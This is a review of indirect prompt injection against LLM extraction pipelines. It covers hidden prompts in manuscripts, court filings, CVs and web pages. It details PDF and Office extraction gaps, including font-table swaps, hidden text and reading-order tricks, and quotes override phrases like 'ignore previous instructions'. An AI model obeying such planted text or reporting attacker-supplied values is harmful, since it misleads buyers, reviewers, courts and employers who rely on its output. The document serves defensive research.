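# Indirect prompt injection through documents in language-model extraction pipelines and human review

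## How a document becomes an extracted value, and where an attacker can act

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker has no access to the software, but puts text into something the model will process for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. The model then does what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked.

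The attack matters to any organisation that uses a model to extract figures and facts from documents written by outsiders. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) lists industrial uses that researchers have already built or tested: converting technical datasheets into standard product records, reading the composition of chemicals from safety data sheets, checking supplier offers, and interpreting irregular tables in customs paperwork. Employers screen CVs similarly. The people who write these documents usually care what the model extracts, since suppliers want their offers to comply and applicants want interviews.

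### From file to approved value

An *extraction pipeline* is software that turns a document into text, has a language model fill in predefined fields or write a summary, and passes the result on. An *extracted value* is one filled field, such as an amount, a date or a yes/no finding.

In an invented example, a manufacturer buys steel brackets that must hold at least 20 kilonewtons (kN) before they break. A supplier sends a PDF test certificate showing a failure load of 12 kN, but the manufacturer's pipeline records 21 kN. The path from page to record is the usual one and has five steps.

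1. The file arrives by email or through an upload form. Anyone who opens it in a PDF viewer sees 12 kN.
2. A program called an *extractor* converts the file into text. The extractor works from the file's internal code, while the person in front of a screen looks at the *rendered page*, which a different program has drawn from the same code.
3. The pipeline joins the extracted text to an instruction, here a request for the failure load in kN, and sends the two together to the model.
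4. The model returns an answer and the pipeline writes it to a field. The field now holds the number 21 and, unless somebody designed the pipeline to keep more, nothing about where on the certificate the number came from.
5. A person approves the record, perhaps with the certificate open beside it and perhaps not. After that the purchasing system treats 21 kN as a fact about the bracket.

Step 2 gets little attention because it is normally out of sight. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) points out that users do not ordinarily see the extractor's text alongside the page. A pipeline could skip the extractor and give the model images of the pages, but *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) says that text extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much for Office documents and is the dominant method in practice.

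### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Step 3 is where the classic attack takes effect. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the formulation that most later work uses. Their running case is a hiring manager whose software asks whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a programming library, and then appends the text of the applicant's CV. Call the instruction *s* and the text of the document *x*. The model receives one string, *s* followed by *x*, and returns an answer to it. An attacker who can alter the document replaces *x* with *x′*, so the model receives

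*p* = *s* + *x′*

where the plus sign means only that the software joins the two pieces of text end to end. In the certificate example *s* is the manufacturer's request for the failure load and *x′* is whatever text the extractor got out of the supplier's altered PDF. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, repeat the same formula in their survey of attacks on language models.

Injection is possible because the pipeline joins its instructions and the document into one text. Databases had a similar problem, since a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text separately so that the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no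 equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can put markers around the document and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside them. David C expects such measures to lower the risk, but thinks there is a good chance that none will ever remove it in the way parameterised queries did for databases.

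Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggest that the markers may fail because models infer who is speaking largely from the style of a passage, even when its label names a different source. A model can therefore give a line on a certificate some of the authority of a request from the buyer's own staff if it sounds like one.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and in the early examples a user typed hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks in which the hostile text is planted in content the model reads. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer the Bing Chat assistant in Microsoft Edge's sidebar. Most of the harms they listed were dramatic, such as data theft, fraud and self-spreading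 malware, but they also described a less conspicuous one, in which planted text makes the model summarize a document or email incorrectly. They thought this risk would grow where the user finds the answer hard to check, for instance because the document is long or in a foreign language, which are both common reasons for buying an extraction pipeline.

### What the attacker controls and what the attacker wants

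The attacker controls only the document, which makes them weak by the standards of computer security. Liu and Jia's group assume that the attacker cannot change the instruction and that the model is intact. Liu and Ming likewise rule out access to the model's weights, its standing instructions or the software that prepares the file. Li adds that the file is valid and opens normally, so the attack does not depend on a bug that crashes or hijacks the extractor. A *crafted document* is one that an attacker has altered within these limits so that the pipeline outputs a wrong value.

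How much the attacker has to know is less settled. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, model an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can foresee which decisions their documents will feed but does not know the exact task the user will set. This matters little for a test certificate, since anyone who buys a load-bearing part will want its failure load. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, study commercial software that helps investigators examine seized devices. They note that a vendor ships the same prompts and workflow to every customer, so an adversary can obtain the product and experiment on it privately, long before any real case. The adversary's version has to match the investigator's, which limits this, but the same reasoning would apply to an off-the-shelf invoice reader.

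These attacks differ in aim from most public demonstrations, in which the model prints a slogan or abandons its task. Watson and colleagues sort injected text into five kinds by purpose: overriding the original instructions, suppressing information, falsifying it, breaking the required format, and leaking data. Most of these are of little use to a supplier with a weak bracket. An answer in the wrong format may well fail at step 4, and a slogan in a number field would alert the first person to look at it. The supplier benefits from falsifying the load, or from suppressing a failed test so that only the passes remain. The number 21 has the right type and unit and is within a believable range, so format checks will pass it.

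An attack can succeed even if close examination would expose the false output. Breitinger and colleagues count an attack as successful if the examiner would probably accept the result without close scrutiny, because people tend to check a machine's answer less than their own work. A warning from the model changes their score only if it is specific enough to direct the examiner to the error.

Dividing the work between people also helps the attacker. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. At the manufacturer, an engineer might open the certificate and notice nothing odd, while a purchasing clerk sees only the extracted value of 21. Neither would compare that value with the number in the certificate.

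### Three routes to a wrong value

A crafted certificate can turn 12 kN into 21 kN in three quite different ways.

The best known is an *injected instruction*, text in the document that tells the model what to do. The supplier adds a line telling the model to report 21 kN. The model then receives both the true figure and an instruction to ignore it, and the attack works if the model follows that instruction. Breitinger and colleagues describe this as text that acts on the reader. Only the model is likely to comply, whereas a clerk who saw the line would more likely call the supplier, so attackers tend to hide it.

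An *injected claim* is false text that reads as ordinary content and gives no order, for example a remark that a retest gave 21 kN and replaces the earlier result. The model then has to choose between two figures, and it can follow the manufacturer's instruction faithfully and still pick the false one. A person who read the remark might well do the same. Breitinger and colleagues observe that filters that search for commands miss such claims. However, a false claim does not always succeed. They also cite an experiment in which planted comments that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

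Injected claims also take more forms than a false number. Zhang and colleagues describe a refund dispute in which the platform's record allows $899.99 and the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer can demand the larger sum, cite an invented policy that adds repair costs, warn that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, state that the system cannot process less, explain that the displayed figure leaves out an allowance, or assert that the larger sum is the authorised total. All six lead to the same wrong payment. Wording does not reliably separate instructions from claims, since an attacker can phrase a false interpretation as a command ("read this figure as...") and a demand as a plain statement. Some test sets contain text that could be classed as either.

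The last route is *extraction divergence*, a difference between the extractor's text and the rendered page. It needs no added text. The supplier alters the file's internal code so that the page still displays 12 kN while the extractor returns 21 kN. PDF and Office files both allow this, and in a spreadsheet it can be done with a display format that shows a stored 1,000,000 as $1,000. Liu and Ming divide the possible damage into claims that the extractor's text adds to the page, claims in it that contradict the page, and claims it leaves out. The certificate is an example of contradiction. The model receives only the 21 kN figure and reports it correctly. The error was complete at step 2, so even a model that resists every injected instruction would still report 21 kN.

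An attacker can also use divergence in the other two routes. Text that the extractor picks up but the page does not show is a form of divergence. It can carry an instruction or a claim to the model without the human reviewer noticing.

A supplier can also commit fraud without attacking the pipeline. If the supplier prints 21 kN on a certificate for a bracket that failed at 12 kN, the certificate is a forgery and the pipeline accurately extracts the false value. Comparing the record with the page would not expose the fraud. The manufacturer would need an independent source, such as the test laboratory's own files.

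### What counts as prompt injection

Everyone agrees that an injected instruction is prompt injection, but the other two routes qualify only in a broad sense. Liu and colleagues define prompt injection as inserting an instruction, alone or with data, and explicitly exclude data alone. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of attack patterns, covers injected text that overrides a trusted instruction. A false retest result would seem not to count under that wording, because it leaves the manufacturer's instruction fully in force. Li classes extraction divergence as a "misinformation" threat rather than prompt injection, because it changes how the model reads the document but not the task.

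Zhang and colleagues instead distinguish injection from misinformation by the source's authority. For them, content is an injection, regardless of its grammar, when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. If the source does have that right, a false claim is misinformation. Li's paper uses "misinformation" in a different sense. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a related proposal, treating injection as a flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends what to whom and under which conditions.

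The authority test is awkward to apply to the supplier's certificate because the manufacturer chose that document as its source for the failure load. If the instruction is only to extract what the certificate states, a false remark about a retest is misinformation by this test. But if the instruction is to take the load from the laboratory's signed results table, the same remark is an injection, since it has no authority to override the table. A pipeline designer can settle part of the question in advance by specifying which part of the document determines each field. The model may still get the value wrong, but there is then a stated rule to check it against.

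The labels matter in practice because a product advertised as stopping prompt injection may have been tested only against injected instructions. Those tests provide little evidence about how it handles false claims and none about whether an extractor returns the wrong digits.

### Ordinary error

A pipeline can also record 21 for 12 without an attack. Swapped digits are a common error, and an attacker may prefer a value that looks like one. Systems make many mistakes without being attacked. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier system for converting technical datasheets into standard records, whose developers reported effective generation rates of 62% to 79%. Breitinger and colleagues mention tests in which models listed files that did not exist in the evidence. Extraction divergence can also occur without an attack, because accountants routinely show figures in thousands.

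A wrong value therefore does not prove an attack. To show that a crafted document caused it, a tester needs a *matched control*, the same document and prompt without the attack. If the clean certificate repeatedly yields 12 kN and the altered one yields 21 kN, the alteration is the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 90 cases without any injection to confirm that the task was solvable. Watson and colleagues also made 150 runs without an attack, but they scored attacks by searching the output for telltale text and did not check whether the unattacked outputs were correct, so their figures can show how often planted content reached the output but not how often the same pipeline would have been wrong without it.

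## Crafted documents found in hiring, peer review, courts and on the web

Crafted documents are already in circulation, but most of the evidence is about attempts rather than their effects. Finding out whether an attempt changed an output requires the output and a matched control, and the people who find hidden text usually have only the document.

### Commands addressed to reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) reports a later search that found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had found. The instructions were hidden using white text and microscopic type.

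Ten of the manuscripts contained instructions to write a positive review, and two of those also contained instructions not to mention negatives. Three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and another two combined both requests. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to list, such as figure formatting. The outlines are the most carefully designed type, because an editor might question a review that found no faults.

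Lin found the manuscripts by searching arXiv for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW". The same searches on four other preprint servers found nothing, nor did a Google Scholar search of published papers. The practice may be confined to computer science, or the searches may have missed cases elsewhere, because a phrase search finds only known wording in public files. An author could add the instruction to the copy sent to a conference and delete it before posting the paper. Lin therefore treats 18 as a minimum count, not a rate. Lin also takes the near-identical wording as a sign that authors copied from one another, which is plausible, though searching for known phrases would tend to find similar wording anyway.

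### Commands addressed to courts

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, penalised lawyers whose statement of claim contained white text on a white background. According to *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, the text instructed any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The likely target was the opposing lawyers, since they would write the defence. The court's own AI tool, Galileu, flagged the passage and alerted the judge, according to a court notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). The penalty was 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,000 based on the value of R$842,500.87 that Sagin gives in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

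More cases followed. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes one in Bahia, where Galileu again detected the text and the court fined the lawyer. IAB's *Indicação nº 61/2026* (2026), from a Brazilian lawyers' institute, reports a growing number of such petitions. Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), issued in June by the council that oversees Brazil's courts, proposes measures for preventing, detecting and auditing hidden commands.

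The best-documented case is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in the Connecticut Superior Court. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, asked for a default (a ruling against an opponent who fails to respond in time), and the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 the plaintiff filed a new motion and hid instructions in it in white three-point type, under the heading and again at the end. The instructions were for any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and to work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the court's order at length.

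404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court noticed more white space in this filing and the next than in the plaintiff's others. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) adds that the judge, Walter Spader, was reading on paper. The hidden lines still took up space on the page. Hidden text that left no gap would not have given the judge that clue.

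Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain, and the plaintiff responded by filing more documents with hidden text, this time jokes and a link to a video. On 6 August Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically. The plaintiff may continue the case but must file paper copies at the clerk's office. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, explains that Connecticut's new court rule on AI requires people to check what their own tools produce but does not mention tampering with what other people's tools will read. Spader relied instead on the general duties of good faith and candour and on the court's inherent authority. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer.

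The law firm Alston & Bird expects paper filing to prevent a repetition because it regards prompt injection as an inherently digital tactic. The plaintiff disagreed, telling 404 Media that light-grey text could remain visible on paper and be captured when the courthouse scans the page. White text would disappear in printing, but the objection is plausible for faint text, which a scanner might detect and a clerk might miss.

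### The claim that the text was a trap

Some of the people who hid commands said they were testing for AI use. One manuscript author defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who let a model do their work. The Connecticut plaintiff called the hidden text an audit, saying that nobody would find it unless an AI system read the filings, and that the system's reaction would then confirm that the court was using AI.

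The defence has some basis, because real traps of this kind exist. Some teachers hide a line in an assignment that tells a model to include the words "Frankenstein" and "banana", and an essay containing both suggests that the student used a model. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a survey of web pages, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted 2,499 similar instructions, many of which asked any AI to include a certain word in its response. They appeared in places such as forums and sign-up forms.

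Lin answers that a genuine trap would use a neutral or plainly damaging instruction, such as one to review a completely different paper. The instructions in the 18 manuscripts consistently favoured the authors. They would also have made poor traps, because people write favourable reviews without a model. An author who received one could not tell from it whether the reviewer had used a model, but would still have the favourable review. The plaintiff's instruction would have been a poor trap for the same reason.

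Spader gave a different reason for disbelieving the plaintiff, which was that an honest person could have raised the question of AI in plain, visible words. This argument is weaker because a trap has to be hidden to work. The instruction's content is better evidence of its purpose than the fact that it was hidden.

The trap defence also assumes that a rule restricts reviewers' use of AI. According to figures Lin cites, 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Lin accepts that some authors may have copied the text naively rather than to deceive, and classes the practice as a "questionable research practice", a lesser category than fabrication or plagiarism. Lin would let journals set the traps themselves. A journal could hide a request that gives no author an advantage, such as replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic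 one that looks the same, and then search the submitted reviews for the Cyrillic letter.

### Hidden qualifications in CVs

The largest count for a single kind of document comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030, about 1%. Applicants had hidden text using methods such as one-point type and lettering in the background colour. The researchers' detector first picked out barely visible text, and a language model then judged whether each passage was deliberate or a formatting accident.

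In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text was professional content, such as lists of skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Instructions to the model accounted for 9.5% of the flagged CVs in a set covering July 2024 to November 2025, and for 4.3% in another set reaching back to 2019. The two sets together contained roughly 140 CVs with instructions, so counting only instructions as prompt injection gives a rate of about 0.07% of all CVs, or one in 1,400.

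When the researchers checked flagged CVs by hand, they asked whether the text was present, hard to see and meant to manipulate screening. They did not check whether applicants had the skills listed in the hidden text, so some of these CVs may have put correct values into the employer's records.

Applicants were already hiding keywords in their CVs in 2019, before employers commonly screened CVs with language models, presumably to influence ordinary keyword searches. In the longer-running set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits 2024 but not the later fall. In the newer set, the estimated number of such CVs kept rising because more people were applying. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt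 injection caused the rate to rise and that fear of detection caused it to fall, but they did not test either idea.

They call their 1% a conservative lower bound because they expect the detector to have missed some cases, but their own checks make this less certain. In a subset of 62,029 CVs, the detector flagged 793, and manual inspection of samples suggests that about 683 of those were real. A second detector, which compares an image of each page with the extracted text, found 41 real cases that the first had missed, bringing the total to about 724. The true number exceeds the 793 flagged only if both detectors missed more than about 70 others.

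The detectors may have missed some CVs with hidden content. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues inspected 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. At the usual 95% confidence level, however, that result is compatible with hidden content in up to 3% of the passed CVs, three times the headline figure.

### Instructions on web pages

In their survey, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections. They found 12,075 of these among 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found the rest by searching for telltale phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, so dividing all 15,387 by 1.2 billion gives the wrong rate. Within Common Crawl, the injections were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

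Site operators planted about four fifths of the Common Crawl injections themselves. Many of the instructions were meant for programs that copy web pages in bulk. Across the whole collection, the most common aim was to spoil the model's output, for instance by making it return random numbers. Thousands more injections were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material. Only 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, including 502 that called for positive reviews and 48 that promoted a job candidate. These two groups are the most similar to a supplier's false certificate.

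About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. More than half of the total, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends before the page. A certificate that arrives by email has no HTTP headers, so the 70% figure does not apply to PDFs.

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and then reviewed the matches. About half were not injections, for example because the page was a tutorial on the subject. Like any search for commands, this one misses most injected claims. The CV study suggests that this gap is large, since two general-purpose detectors designed to spot instructions found only 7 and 5 of 100 confirmed cases of hidden text. Lin's search for known commands would have missed the same kind of content.

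The CV detector identifies hidden text by visual signs, whether or not the text contains commands. It would mark a CV as clean if a false claim appeared in ordinary black type or if text was hidden in a way the detector does not check.

### Whether any output changed

None of these sources documents a review, hiring decision or ruling that planted text changed. In the Connecticut case, Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no AI review to influence. 404 Media gave the plaintiff's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion, so the attack failed in this one test. When asked about prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it.

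Lin tried some of the hidden prompts and found that they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative or critical review. Lin also cites experiments in which injected text raised the scores models gave to papers, but nobody has shown that any of the 18 manuscripts received a better review. The outcome would depend on whether the reviewer used a model and what they asked it to do.

Khodayari and colleagues measured compliance with injections in web pages, running 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Extractors usually deliver something closer to plain text. However, most of the injections in the survey bluntly told the model to abandon its task, so the low rates are weak evidence of how models respond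 to injected claims.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had no record of who was hired or rejected, and they chose not to test the attacks on live hiring systems. They suspect that hidden skills work better than commands, because screening software often sorts a CV into fields and matches those against the job requirements.

The court cases are known because somebody noticed the injected text. An attack that succeeded would leave a believable value in a record, and nobody would have a reason to report it.

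## How the text a model reads can differ from the page a person sees

Most of the hidden text in the manuscripts, motions and CVs was white or tiny. The text extracted from a PDF or Office file can differ from the rendered page in many other ways, several of which involve no hidden text.

### Two readings of one file

A PDF stores text as drawing commands, each of which gives a position on the page, a font and a series of number codes. To display the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the matching shape, called a glyph. The viewer can draw the shape "1" without any information identifying it as a digit.

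An extractor needs that information to return characters. According to Liu and Ming, it first uses a table in the file that assigns a character to each code. If the table is missing, it uses the names the font gives its glyphs, and if that fails too, it treats the code itself as a character number. None of these steps involves the shape on the page. A file can therefore display a "1" that the extractor returns as a "2", even though the viewer and the extractor both follow the PDF standard.

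The standard separates the two processes because some fonts number their glyphs in unusual ways, and the table lets people search and copy the text anyway. The standard does not require the extracted text to match the page. The format is older than language models, so its designers did not have to consider a reader that would receive only the extracted text.

Office files separate content from display even more thoroughly. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of linked parts. A report's body and footers can be in different parts, as can a spreadsheet number and the rule for displaying it. Li breaks extraction into three decisions: which content to include, whether to apply the display rules, and how to arrange content from a two-dimensional page in a single sequence. Office programs make their own versions of these decisions when they display a file. The specification is more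 than 5,000 pages long, and extractors differ in how much of it they implement.

The problem is older than language models. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point to PDF Mirage, a 2017 attack that made online services extract different content from what people saw. They also explain that the error is hard to correct later because extraction can discard the positions, drawing settings and font data that show a passage was invisible. The model then receives white text and black text in the same form.

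### When a difference matters

Extracted text rarely matches a page exactly. Line breaks move, and page numbers turn up in the middle of sentences. Liu and Ming therefore compare claims instead of characters. Let *V*(*D*) be the set of claims a person can see in document *D*, and let *X*ₑ(*D*) be the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* returns. They set two conditions:

- *Soundness*: *X*ₑ(*D*) contains no material claim that is absent from *V*(*D*) or contradicts it.
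- *Completeness*: *X*ₑ(*D*) omits no claim in *V*(*D*) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it changes the correct answer to a question or the facts a correct summary should contain.

The text extracted from the altered certificate for the steel bracket is neither sound nor complete. It gives 21 kN, which contradicts the page, and omits the true figure of 12 kN. If the extractor returned both figures, the text would be complete but still unsound. Dropping a footnote that limits the result to room temperature would also make the text incomplete, even if nothing in it were false.

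The conditions apply to a document and an extractor together. One extractor may reproduce a certificate intact while another gives the wrong load, so a buyer cannot rely on a test that used different software. Whether an error matters also depends on the task. A wrong test date does not affect a question about the load, but it may change the answer to whether the certificate is still valid.

### Four families of differences in PDFs

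Liu and Ming call each reproducible difference an extraction gap. To find these gaps, they used a language model and a machine-readable version of the PDF standard to suggest places where two programs might treat the same construct differently. They tested these suggestions by running 532 groups of generated files through several PDF programs, and the extracted text differed in 72 groups. After merging duplicates and discarding unstable cases, they had 25 gaps, 14 of which had no counterpart in the earlier attack research they surveyed. They do not claim the list is complete.

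In a *semantic override*, the text stored in the file for extraction differs from the characters shown on the page. One version swaps digits in the font's table, so the certificate could show 12 while the extractor returns 21. The swap would affect every 1 and 2 in that font, so a test from 2026 would be dated 1016. Another version uses an accessibility feature to replace a single word or number. In one illustration, the page shows "SAFE" and extractors that support the feature return "FRAUD". A filter that removes invisible text would find nothing to remove in either case.

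A *malicious font* produces the same mismatch by changing the shapes drawn for character codes. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, describe fonts that draw an "a", for example, wherever the file contains the code for "3". A person sees normal words, while the extractor returns the characters the codes normally stand for. None of the 60 antivirus products the researchers tried flagged the fonts. They suggest that such products mostly look for known malware and executable code.

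Xiong and colleagues also measured whether text hidden in this way affected models' answers. In PDFs, it succeeded in 70% of trials when it promoted a corporate slogan and 63% when it promoted a political view. On web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%. These rates are historical, since the models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. They also reflect both whether the font delivered the planted text and whether the model then acted on it.

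A font can also keep a visible passage from the model. LayerX, a security company, built a web page whose font displayed gibberish characters as readable instructions that, if followed, would give an attacker control of the user's computer. The page also contained harmless video-game fiction in tiny, invisible text. In December 2025 the company asked 11 AI assistants whether the page was safe, and none detected the threat. All 11 worked from the page's code without displaying it, so the test supports a conclusion about text-only assistants but not the company's broader claim about "every AI system in the market". Microsoft accepted the company's report, but most of the vendors it contacted considered the problem outside the scope of their security programmes, often because the user still had to be persuaded to act. An extraction pipeline could fail in the same way if a contract displayed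 a penalty clause that the extractor returned as gibberish.

*Hidden text* is the largest of the four PDF families, with 11 gaps. The file stores text that the page does not visibly show, for example because it is transparent, lies beyond the edge of the page, sits behind another object, or belongs to a layer that is switched off. An extractor that decodes text without tracking these properties returns it as ordinary content. A few hidden characters are enough to change an extracted value. One test page shows the review code LARK-27, but a hidden suffix turns the extracted code into LARK-27XQ9.

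In a *reading-order* gap, the model receives the same text a person sees, but in a different order. A PDF places each piece of text by its coordinates, and the file can store the pieces in any order. In one test, a person reading across the rows of a two-column layout sees A, B, C, D, E, F, while some extractors return A, C, E, B, D, F. This is most dangerous in tables. Suppose the certificate lists "design load" and "failure load" in the left column and 21 kN and 12 kN in the right. If an extractor returns the two labels and then the two numbers in reverse order, the model will probably pair the failure load with 21 kN instead of 12 kN.

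The remaining eight gaps concern *font decoding* and arise when the file lacks information that extractors use to identify characters. Viewers can still draw the page, but extractors have to infer the characters, and their results differ. For one page that displays "ABC", some extractors return "CAB" because they rely on misleading glyph names. In other cases, extractors combine codes in pairs and return Chinese characters for English text. Such garbled output could make a figure unreadable, but it is of little use to a supplier who needs the extracted text to show a believable 21.

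### Tests on PDF software and services

Liu and Ming ran one test file for each gap through 16 PDF processing stacks, which are programs or combinations of programs. Ten of the stacks both display pages and extract text, so the researchers could compare each one's text with its own rendering. The two differed on 22 of the 25 files in PDFium, an open-source PDF library, and on nine in Adobe Acrobat, the fewest of the ten. The other six stacks only extract text, and each returned wrong content for 10 to 20 files. Every gap affected at least one stack.

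A program can have a low count without having handled the files well. Acrobat failed to export text from several of the font-decoding files, and the study records those failures separately. The six text-only stacks were also protected by accident in one case. None returned the false replacement for a single word, because they did not apply the accessibility feature, but all six accepted the altered font table.

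The researchers next tested seven commercial services through the vendors' official programming interfaces (APIs), using models available in March 2026. The documents contained false claims or answers but no instructions to the model, and the prompts were ordinary requests for a summary or a short answer. The researchers counted a service as exposed to a gap if at least one of ten calls returned the attacker's content as fact. Gemini 3 was exposed to the fewest gaps, 12, and GPT-5.4 to the most, 21.

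Counting a combination of gap, service and task as successful if it worked in one of ten calls is lenient, but few results depended on this criterion. Of the 169 successful combinations, 161 worked in at least eight calls. An attacker needs only one gap, so a service with 12 gaps is not necessarily much safer than one with 21.

For the matched controls, the researchers removed the gap from each document and kept the visible text and the prompt. They ran each of the 36 pairings of a gap with a task five times on each of seven services, for a total of 1,260 runs. None returned the attacker's claim or answer, although a model could have answered incorrectly in some other way.

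Exposure also depended on how the file reached the model. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's API, 19 in web chat and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 through Anthropic's API and 19 in web chat. Three Anthropic models of different capability were exposed to the same 15 gaps through the API, which suggests that the shared file-handling software mattered more than the model. Ollama and LM Studio, two desktop applications for running models locally, also passed false content to the model, for 16 and 17 gaps respectively.

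Gemini's web chat was exposed to none of the gaps in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but to 21 when the researchers put the same attacks at the end of a 120-page document. They infer that the service reads page images for shorter files and switches to extracted text for long ones, possibly to save money. The user receives no notice of the change. A buyer who tested the service with a one-page certificate could wrongly conclude that it would handle a long technical file safely.

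A model can still answer incorrectly when it has an image of the page. According to Anthropic's documentation, its PDF feature supplies the text of each page together with an image of it. If the test used this feature, Sonnet 4.6 received an image of the correct page along with the faulty text, and still gave the attacker's version for 15 gaps.

### Hidden, missing and rearranged content in Office files

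Li tested ten widely used open-source extractors by putting unique marker strings in different places in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, running the extractors, and searching the output for the markers. In 31 channels, the paper's term for places that can hold text, at least one extractor's output differed from what the Office program displays by default.

In 19 of those channels, extractors returned content that the default view hides. These channels included hidden rows and sheets in Excel, hidden text in Word, and speaker notes, hidden slides and image descriptions in PowerPoint. Microsoft's markitdown, a tool that converts files to text for language models, returned content from nine such channels in PowerPoint alone.

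In the other 12 channels, extractors dropped content that a person could see. Eight of these were in Word, where two extractors each missed six of the eight, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Li's example is a pump manual that gives the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in the footer. An extractor that reads only the main body misses the limit. Every sentence in the model's summary may still be true, so a reviewer who checked each one against the manual would find no error.

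Text boxes on a slide have positions but no defined reading order. One of Li's slides reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", which makes the contractor responsible for the client's losses. The three words are in separate boxes whose vertical positions differ too slightly for a person to see. Some extractors follow the order in the file and others sort the boxes strictly by vertical position, and both methods produce "Client indemnifies Contractor". On a similar test slide, four of five PowerPoint extractors returned the boxes in the wrong order.

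Differences can also combine to change a word. Microsoft Word often splits a word into fragments during editing, and all six Word extractors correctly rejoined them. But if an extractor also includes hidden text, it joins a hidden "un" to a visible "authorized" and produces "unauthorized". Because the result is an ordinary word, a filter that examines only the extracted text has nothing to flag.

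### Trials on eight products

Li built five attacks from these differences and tested them on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are programs that let a model write and run code to inspect files. None of the documents contained an instruction to the model. Li counted an attack as successful if the response adopted the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy. Each attack was run ten times on each product, as deployed in October 2026, for 400 trials in total. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

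| Attack | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft 365 Copilot | GitHub Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden claim | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing footer | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Number format | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Text-box order | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden "un" | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
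| Success rate | 100% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 86% | 82% | 24% | 22% |

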